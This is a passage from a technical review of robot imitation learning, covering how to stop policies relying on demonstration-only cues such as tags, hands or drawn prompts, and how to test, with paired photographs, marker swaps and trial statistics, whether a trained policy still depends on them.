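*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) needs only the order of the recordings, not pairs or labels that separate the two sets. A detector goes through the recordings' features in that order and measures each one's distance to its nearest neighbor so far. If conditions stay the same, each new distance has a random rank among the distances. The detector computes the winnings of a gambler who bets against this randomness. These winnings grow when conditions change, for instance when the teacher switches to a table of another color. Training adds the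 winnings to the task loss, so the encoder learns features that do not reveal the switch.

In a simulated test, a robot learned from 300 demonstrations to put a red block in a bowl. The colors of the table and bowl changed slightly after every 100 of them. When the test colors differed much more, behavior cloning performed far worse than in training, while Majumdar's policy remained robust.

This approach can remove a policy's dependence only on things that vary in the demonstrations. Majumdar changed the blue and green components of the colors and notes that the policy could still fail if the red component changed. If a marker stays on the cup throughout recording, the detector has no variation to find, so the teacher would have to remove the marker partway through.

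A loss that hides changes can also remove useful information. If the teacher moves the coffee machine at the same time as removing the marker, the loss also penalizes features that encode the machine's position. It would be better to vary the machine's position throughout and change only the marker between the two halves. For classification, Majumdar offers a version that compares only examples with the same label, which helps preserve information about the label, much as EgoBridge's pairing does for the action.

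### Crosshairs and boxes drawn by a model

A model can also draw the prompt, both in training and at deployment. The drawing is then part of the robot's regular input, like an instruction that the user always gives. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VP-VLA*, divide this work between several models:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, works out the current step, and names the object to grasp and the place to put it.
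2. SAM3, a segmentation model, finds both in the overhead image.
3. Software draws a crosshair on the object and a box around the destination in a copy of that image.
4. The robot's policy receives the original images and the copy.

The first model runs again only when the gripper opens or closes, since this usually marks the end of a step.

A policy might ignore the drawings, as many ignore instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore add a grounding loss. At the start of a demonstration and whenever the gripper opens or closes, the vision-language part of the policy also has to output the coordinates of the crosshair or box, choosing from 1,000 positions along each side of the image. The total loss is

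L = L_action + 0.1 · L_grounding

where the second term applies only at those moments and does not train the part of the network that produces actions.

| Test | Without drawings | With drawings |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 simulated tasks | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| SimplerEnv, 4 simulated tasks | 50% | 58.3% |
| Sorting waste, familiar objects | 80% | 87.5% |
| Sorting waste, new objects | 63.3% | 85% |
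| Picking up an egg of a given color, familiar colors | 58.3% | 77.1% |
| Picking up an egg of a given color, new colors | 29.2% | 75% |

In the last four rows, which come from a real robot, the gains were largest with new objects and colors, where the large pretrained models can recognize things that weren't in the demonstrations. In SimplerEnv, three quarters of the average gain came from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket. The drawings also lowered success in two of the five groups of RoboCasa tasks, most clearly when the object started on a plate (from 61% to 53.5%). Wang and colleagues also report good results for placing eggs in a carton, but a person drew those boxes.

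Without the grounding loss, the policy succeeded on 49.4% of RoboCasa trials, barely more than with no drawings. Replacing the crosshair with a dot lowered success to 47.3%. Wang and colleagues did not test a grounding loss on images without drawings, so some of the gain may come from practice at locating objects, as with gaze targets.

On average, the vision-language model took 0.78 seconds per call, SAM3 took 0.36 seconds, and the policy took 0.108 seconds to compute each batch of actions. The coffee task needs new drawings at the start and after the grasp, so waiting for both models would add a little over 2 seconds in total. The paper gives no error rate for the drawings.

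The same segmentation model also produced the drawings in the training data, which helps. Suppose an engineer trained the two-input policy on exact marker readings, then replaced them at deployment with a model's estimates, which have an error variance of 0.25. The policy would rely entirely on the estimates, so its error would be 0.25, worse than the 0.2 it could reach with the camera alone. A policy trained on the estimates from the start would reach 0.11 if their errors were independent of the camera's, though estimates made from the same image would help less.

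### Arrows from planned motions

Wu and colleagues draw arrows that show the robot where to move. In one of their tasks, a robot has to use two arms to lift a box out of a rack. If the right arm starts between the rack's posts, it must go around a post before it can reach the handle. The images look much the same whether or not the arm starts there, but the necessary movement differs.

In simulation, the exact geometry is available, so software can trace one loop through the robot and the object and another along the obstacle. It then computes a whole number that describes how the loops are linked. If the number is wrong for the task, a planner finds a movement that changes it, and the software draws this movement as an arrow on the camera image. A vision-language model learns from these examples to predict first the number and then the points of the arrow. When the real robot works alone,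 it has only the model's predictions.

The table gives results for policies based on π₀ and π₀.₅, in that order. Only π₀ ran on the real robot. The last column shows how often the model predicted the number correctly in unfamiliar simulated scenes.

| Task | Ordinary demonstrations | With arrows and corrections | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a rope (simulated) | 70%, 52% | 66%, 64% | not needed |
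| Threading a cable (simulated) | 49%, 47% | 71%, 77% | 74%, 76% |
| Lifting a box (simulated) | 31%, 45% | 84%, 82% | 92%, 92% |
| Lifting a box (real) | 20% | 60% | not reported |

The policies with arrows also trained on the planner's corrections, which the policies in the first column did not have, so these gains do not come from the arrows alone.

The robot can sometimes recover from a wrong arrow because the model draws a new one after every ten actions. In some real trials, the first arrow directed the arm straight toward the handle, and a later one redirected it around the post. Redrawing the arrow this often should make the robot slower than one with VP-VLA's occasional prompts, since an 8-billion-parameter model has to run twice before each batch of actions. Wu and colleagues do not report the delay.

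They also tested PEEK, an earlier method that draws a path and masks the parts of the image it classifies as irrelevant. It succeeded in 13% and 20% of the cable trials, less than half the rate of the policies without prompts, partly because the mask hid the loop the cable had to pass through. Like feature matching, masking can remove information the task needs.

### Why Task-VIOLA failed on the real robot

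Dai and colleagues got much worse results with a model that supplied guidance at deployment. Task-VIOLA, which segments objects live and gives the policy their features, scored below 15% on all four real kitchen tasks.

They suggest two reasons. First, the policy also receives features of the whole image, including clutter, and has 20 demonstrations or fewer from which to learn to ignore what is irrelevant. Second, segmentation worked well on the recorded images but often failed live. Failures were especially common when the gripper touched an object, so the policy lost its guidance when it was most needed, during the grasp.

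They did not test the two explanations separately. In simulation, Task-VIOLA received perfect object boxes and still did significantly worse than CIVIL, so segmentation errors cannot fully explain the failure. Giving the policy the whole image cannot explain it by itself either, because VP-VLA's policy also receives the whole image. But VP-VLA starts from a large pretrained model, uses a newer segmentation model and trains on more data, with 50 demonstrations per object in the waste-sorting task. Nobody has compared the two methods under the same conditions.

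FiLM, which adjusts the image features according to a language prompt, did considerably better than Task-VIOLA, to the surprise of Dai and colleagues. It needs only the prompt, not live segmentation, and for a fixed task the software could store a sentence such as "pick up the cup". In the cooking task, however, a prompt such as "scoop the meat" would also indicate which movement to make, which a stored sentence could not do.

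### Conditions that favor each choice

| Choice | Favorable conditions |
|---|---|
| Random removal with a flag | The cue is a separate input and will sometimes be available at deployment |
| Demonstrations without the cue | The teacher can do the task without it, across the same range of scenes |
| Corrections during autonomous work | The policy already succeeds some of the time, and a person can take over from outside the camera's view |
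| Feature matching | Inpainting is not good enough to create pairs, and similar movements mean similar situations |
| Drawings by a model | The image shows the target, the objects are often new, and short pauses do no harm |
| Prompts from the user | The user has to tell the robot what to do anyway |

In the coffee task, the tags are always absent at deployment, the objects stay the same, and software can erase the tags from the images by inpainting. Training targets or distillation make better use of the tag readings than random removal does. Joystick corrections would be a sensible addition because they also address drift. Prompts drawn by a model become more attractive if the robot has to work in many kitchens, with cups and machines that no teacher has tagged.

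## Testing whether the finished policy still depends on the cue

A policy can have a low error on held-out demonstrations and still need the tag, because the tag is in those images too. Removing the tag by inpainting does not solve this problem, because the held-out images then contain the same editing traces as the training images.

Govi, Sapienza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation*, showed how large the hidden gap can be. They studied a network that estimates an object's position and orientation from a photograph. It was trained on images from Linemod, a standard dataset in which the objects stand on a board bordered with printed tags. When the test images also showed the tags, the network was correct for 87.7% of the images of an ape figure, 98.5% for a can and 100% for a glue bottle. When the researchers blacked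 out the tags, these figures fell to 1.6%, 3.2% and 30.3%. Some of the fall may have come from the black area itself, which was also new to the network, so a test of a robot policy should remove the tag physically.

### Photographing one scene with and without the marker

A test set of unguided observations is most useful when each one is paired with a guided observation of the same scene. The engineer arranges the cup, the coffee machine and the clutter, fixes the camera's exposure and the arm's position, and takes three photographs: one with the tag on the cup, one without it, and one with the tag back on. If the policy's predictions for the two tagged photographs differ noticeably, the cup or the light has probably changed in between, and the engineer should discard all three photographs.

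All three photographs show the same scene, so the same action is right for each. The engineer can work out that action from the tag reading and compute the unguided error directly. *InCaRPose* (2026), which estimates camera positions inside a car, used a similar procedure. The researchers recorded images with the tags visible, covered the tags, recorded more images, and reused the positions they had measured with the tags.

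Paired photographs can also test whether the policy depends on seeing a teacher's hand. The teacher guides the arm to a point in the task, the arm holds its position, and the teacher steps out of view before the second photograph.

The cup's position should vary as much as it did in the demonstrations, because a robot that reaches for the usual spot would pass a test in which the cup never moves. In *LIBERO-VPro*, hiding the gripper in the camera images harmed the performance of all six models far more than hiding the target object, probably because the policies had learned where objects usually stand. Corrupted images also did more harm while the arm was reaching or carrying than during the grasp, so the pairs should come from several stages of the task.

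### The change in the predicted action

The cheapest test needs no robot motion. The engineer runs the policy on both images of each pair and averages the difference:

D = average of ‖π(o(s, c)) − π(o(s, ∅))‖ over the scenes

The two tagged photographs of each scene provide a baseline for D, since they differ only by camera noise and small disturbances. If the policy generates actions from random numbers, both runs should use the same ones.

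If D is well above the baseline, the marker affects the policy's output, but D doesn't show how. The policy may be using the marker's position, or the marker's absence may have disturbed the policy's other features. A small D suggests that the policy depends little on the marker, though small errors can still grow as the robot acts.

A change in the output also does not mean that the robot will act differently. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions given to four policies to name another object in the same simulated scene. The policies' intermediate action predictions changed, but in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials the robot still went for the original object. The engineer should therefore check the direction of the change as well as its size, as Lin and colleagues did when they swapped images under a fixed instruction.

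### A classifier for guided and unguided features

For the next test, the engineer computes the encoder's features for every image and trains a simple classifier on them to tell guided images from unguided ones. Both images of a pair must go into the same set, training or test, so that the classifier cannot benefit from recognizing the scene. With equal numbers of each kind, a test accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no difference. If the policy was trained on inpainted images, the engineer compares those with the tag-free photographs.

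*In-N-On* (2025) used such a classifier on a policy trained with recordings of people and of a humanoid robot. The classifier could tell the two apart from the ordinary policy's features, but its accuracy fell to about chance after training designed to hide the difference. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, trained classifiers to recognize the camera angle, lighting or image noise. The classifiers' average accuracy was 64.4% on an ordinary policy and 25.4% on one trained to ignore such differences, compared with 21.7% for chance. If the engineer has no labels but knows the order of the recordings, a shift detector can serve a similar purpose. Majumdar ran one on the features of an ordinary policy, and the detector's output rose sharply when the table changed color.

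High classifier accuracy does not prove that the policy uses the difference between guided and unguided observations. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies to rely less on misleading visual cues. Classifiers trained afterwards could still recognize the cues in the features of policies that had stopped following them. The classifiers that ran during training had fallen to chance or below, which is why the test needs a new one.

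A more informative test is whether the features still contain the cup's position. The engineer fits a linear map from the features of tagged images to the cup's position, then applies it to the features of tag-free images. If the error is small on both sets, removing the tag has not disturbed the information the robot needs, even if a classifier can detect that the tag is gone.

### A marker on the wrong object

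To test whether the policy uses the marker's position, the engineer puts the marker on the sugar box and leaves the cup bare. If the robot reaches for the box, it is following the marker. In the two-input example with k = 3, moving the marker 10 centimeters without moving the cup shifts the robot's target by 9 centimeters. The target's shift divided by the marker's shift measures how much the policy depends on the marker, and the engineer can estimate this ratio from photographs before running the robot.

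Published versions of this test mostly use misleading features of the scene instead of a teacher's marker. Gerigk and colleagues trained policies on two tasks, each always paired with its own camera angle, background or cup color, then swapped these features between the tasks. They counted separately how often the robot did the requested task and how often it attempted the other one. Kim and colleagues ran the same kind of test with camera angles, and also on a real arm that had learned to act on red targets from one angle and blue targets from another.

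| Policy and misleading feature | Success when the feature agrees | Success when it conflicts | Robot follows the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, camera angle (simulated) | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| SmolVLA, camera angle (simulated) | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues' ordinary policy, camera angle (simulated) | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| The same kind of policy, camera angle (real) | not reported | 29.7% | 47.2% |
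| SmolVLA-V1, cup color (real) | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| SmolVLA-V1, cup color and background (real) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last column matters because success rates alone would have made SmolVLA look almost as dependent on the camera angle as π₀. SmolVLA failed in 90% of the conflicting trials but never went for the wrong bowl.

Gerigk and colleagues also found a way to predict this behavior without running the robot. They take h, the policy's internal features for a conflicting input, and compare it with two averages of those features from training: h_task, for the requested task, and h_cue, for the task that the misleading cue suggests.

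m = (‖h − h_task‖ − ‖h − h_cue‖) / ‖h_task − h_cue‖

The result is −1 if h equals h_task and +1 if it equals h_cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, m had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the policy followed the cue. Attention was a less reliable guide. Training π₀ to pay less attention to the image made the instruction dominate the measure of what steers the features, but the robot still followed the misleading camera angle in 68% of trials.

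Testing with a misplaced marker can fail to detect a policy that needs a marker in the image but works wherever the marker is. The single neuron in the earlier example behaves this way, because it gives the cup's correct position whenever there is a marker anywhere in the image. The engineer should therefore test the policy with the marker moved and with the marker removed.

### Full trials without the cue

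Only running the robot shows whether it can do the task. The engineer should decide beforehand what counts as success, test the robot on the same scenes with and without the marker, and mix the order of the trials so that a change in lighting or a loosening gripper does not affect one condition more than the other.

The trials with the marker are needed to interpret those without it. If the robot fails equally often in both, the marker's absence is not causing the failures. This comparison is harder when the cue is a guiding hand, because a person holding the arm also changes its motion. KineDex and HALO instead compared policies trained on edited and unedited images, and tested both without the hand.

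Full trials are the most realistic test but the least useful for finding the cause of a failure. The policies trained on unedited KineDex images moved senselessly and failed, but this did not show whether they were relying on the hand or had lost track of the object. The tests that take less effort can distinguish between these explanations.

### Traces left by image editing

If the engineer has inpainted the tags, the policy may depend on the smears left by the inpainting instead. To test this, the engineer runs the same software on a tag-sized patch of empty table in a tag-free photograph and compares the policy's predictions before and after. The predictions should hardly change. Repeating the test with a patch on the cup recreates the training images, and a patch on the sugar box shows whether the policy steers the robot toward the smear.

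If the policy becomes more accurate when the engineer adds a smear to the cup, that is an especially clear warning sign. The smear adds no real information about the scene, so the policy must have learned to use it.

Govi and colleagues found that editing an image can introduce a new cue. They also trained their network on the blacked-out images and tested it with the tags visible. Accuracy fell from 88.5% to 0% for the ape, from 99.2% to 16.7% for the can and from 100% to 40.8% for the glue bottle. Maps of the pixels that influenced the network suggested that, for the glue bottle, it was using the edges of the black area. The software had placed that area using the object's true position and orientation, so the network could infer them from the edges.

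Inpainting a patch of empty table can be too easy a test, because inpainting works well on plain surfaces. Around a closing gripper, it leaves larger smears that change from frame to frame. If the cue is a hand, the engineer should apply recorded hand masks to video of the robot working alone, inpaint the masked areas, and run the policy on the result.

### Removing and swapping the words

Deleting a prompt that the teacher gives only during demonstrations recreates the deployment condition, and replacing its words shows what the policy used them for. Jiang and colleagues ran policies with the original instruction, with random nouns in place of the objects' names, and with an unrelated sentence. The table shows success at the original task for π₀.₅ on the four parts of LIBERO.

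| Part of LIBERO | Original instruction | Random nouns | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99% | 66.4% |
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Goal | 98% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |

Random nouns hardly affected performance except in Goal, where different tasks share the same scene and the robot needs the words to choose between them. The unrelated sentence hurt performance everywhere, perhaps partly because the text was unfamiliar.

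A stricter test of whether the robot follows the instruction is to replace the object's name with that of another visible object. On a real robot, π₀.₅ went for the newly named object in 10.8% of trials and the original one in 80.8%. GR00T N1.7 did so in 4.2% and 94.2% of trials, respectively. Simple classifiers could identify the new object's name from both policies' features almost perfectly, which again shows that a policy's features can contain information that doesn't control the robot's actions.

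A policy that ignores a swapped name may still fail when the prompt is empty, because an empty prompt is a new kind of input. If it fails, supplying the same fixed sentence on every run may be enough to fix the problem.

### What 20 trials can show

If the robot fails in all 20 trials, its true success rate may still be above zero. A policy with success rate p fails 20 times in a row with probability (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 0.025, the share that a two-sided 95% interval leaves at each end, gives p = 0.168, so the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 17%. Likewise, Gao and colleagues note that 20 successes in 20 trials only put the lower limit at 83.2%. With ten trials, the interval is wider. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives an upper limit of 28% for no successes in ten, using the Wilson interval, which is slightly narrower than the one calculated here.

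KineDex's result without inpainting is convincing despite these limits. All 180 independent trials across nine tasks failed, which puts the average success rate below about 2%.

HALO's result is harder to judge because Yang and colleagues do not state the number of trials. Removing the hands raised success from 55% to 85%. With 20 trials per condition, the counts would be 11 and 17, and a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the editing made no difference (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.08). With 40 trials per condition, the p-value would be about 0.007.

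One policy may still be better than the other when the p-value is above 0.05. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares a policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials with one that succeeded in 11 of 17. Assuming that every success rate was equally likely before the trials, it calculates an 11% probability that the second policy is actually better, so an engineer who has to choose one would still take the first.

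Detecting small differences takes far more trials. According to Gao and colleagues, distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* reports that its grocery-packing robot's wrong choices fell from 3 in 20 to none after further training, but even that difference has a p-value of 0.23, which is not statistically significant.

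Testing the robot in the same scenes with and without the marker makes better use of robot time than using separate scenes for each condition. Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 scenes with the marker and 12 of the same 20 without it. Treated as separate samples, these counts give a p-value of 0.06. If six scenes changed from success to failure when the marker was removed and none changed the other way, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 2 · (1/2)⁶ = 0.03.

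All these calculations assume independent trials, but twenty photographs from one video provide closer to one independent scene than twenty. The results also apply only to the trained network that was tested. When Gerigk and colleagues trained π₀.₅ three times with their remedy for misleading camera angles, two of the networks stopped following the angle, but the third still followed it in about 90% of conflicting trials.

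### A constructed diagnosis

The following example and its numbers are invented. A team trains a robot to pick up a cup, using demonstrations in which the cup has a tag on it. The policy receives only camera images and outputs the point the gripper should move to. Its error on held-out demonstrations is 0.6 centimeters, but without the tag the robot misses the cup in 19 of 20 trials. With the tag back on, it succeeds in 18 of 20.

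The team photographs 30 new scenes with and without the tag. The predicted point moves by 0.2 centimeters between two tagged photographs of the same scene, and by 6.7 centimeters when the tag is removed. A classifier recognizes tag-free images with 99% accuracy, which is consistent with the policy depending on the tag but does not prove it. The team then moves the tag to the sugar box. The predicted point moves 90% of the way to the box even though the cup is in plain view, which shows that the policy has learned to find the tag.

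The team inpaints over the tags and uses their readings as training targets for the encoder. The new policy succeeds in 11 of 20 trials without tags. Its average error on tag-free photographs is 2.9 centimeters, but falls to 0.9 centimeters when the team adds an inpainted patch to the cup. An inpainted patch on the sugar box moves the predicted point 30% of the way toward the box, so the policy is partly following the inpainted patches.

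For the third version, the team inpaints random patches on all objects in the training images, so that a smear left by inpainting no longer identifies the cup.

| Test | Tags visible in training | Tags inpainted | Random patches added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations | 0.6 cm | 0.8 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Error on tag-free photographs | 6.8 cm | 2.9 cm | 1.1 cm |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 99% | 90% | 78% |
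| Shift toward a tag or patch on the sugar box | 90% (tag) | 30% (patch) | 2% (patch) |
| Successes without tags | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The error on held-out demonstrations rises with each version while the robot gets better. The classifier still beats chance at the end, but the policy no longer acts on the difference the classifier detects. From the trials alone, the last improvement, from 11 to 17 successes, could be due to chance. The photographs also support it, since the error and the patch's influence both fell sharply across 30 scenes.

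Other results would have pointed to other remedies:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The robot finds the cup with the tag on the wrong object, but not with no tag | The features depend on the tag's presence | Add tag-free images to the training data, or match the features across pairs |
| Predictions on tag-free photographs are accurate, but the trials fail | Drift, or recorded positions that leave out the force | Corrections during autonomous work, or force-corrected actions |
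| The tag-free image does not show which of two cups is right | Missing information | An instruction, another sensor, or demonstrations that follow a visible rule |
| Deleting the prompt causes failure, but swapping the name does not change the target | An unfamiliar empty prompt | A stored sentence, or training with some prompts removed |
| The robot fails equally often with and without the tag | A problem unrelated to the tag | Better demonstrations or a better view of the scene |
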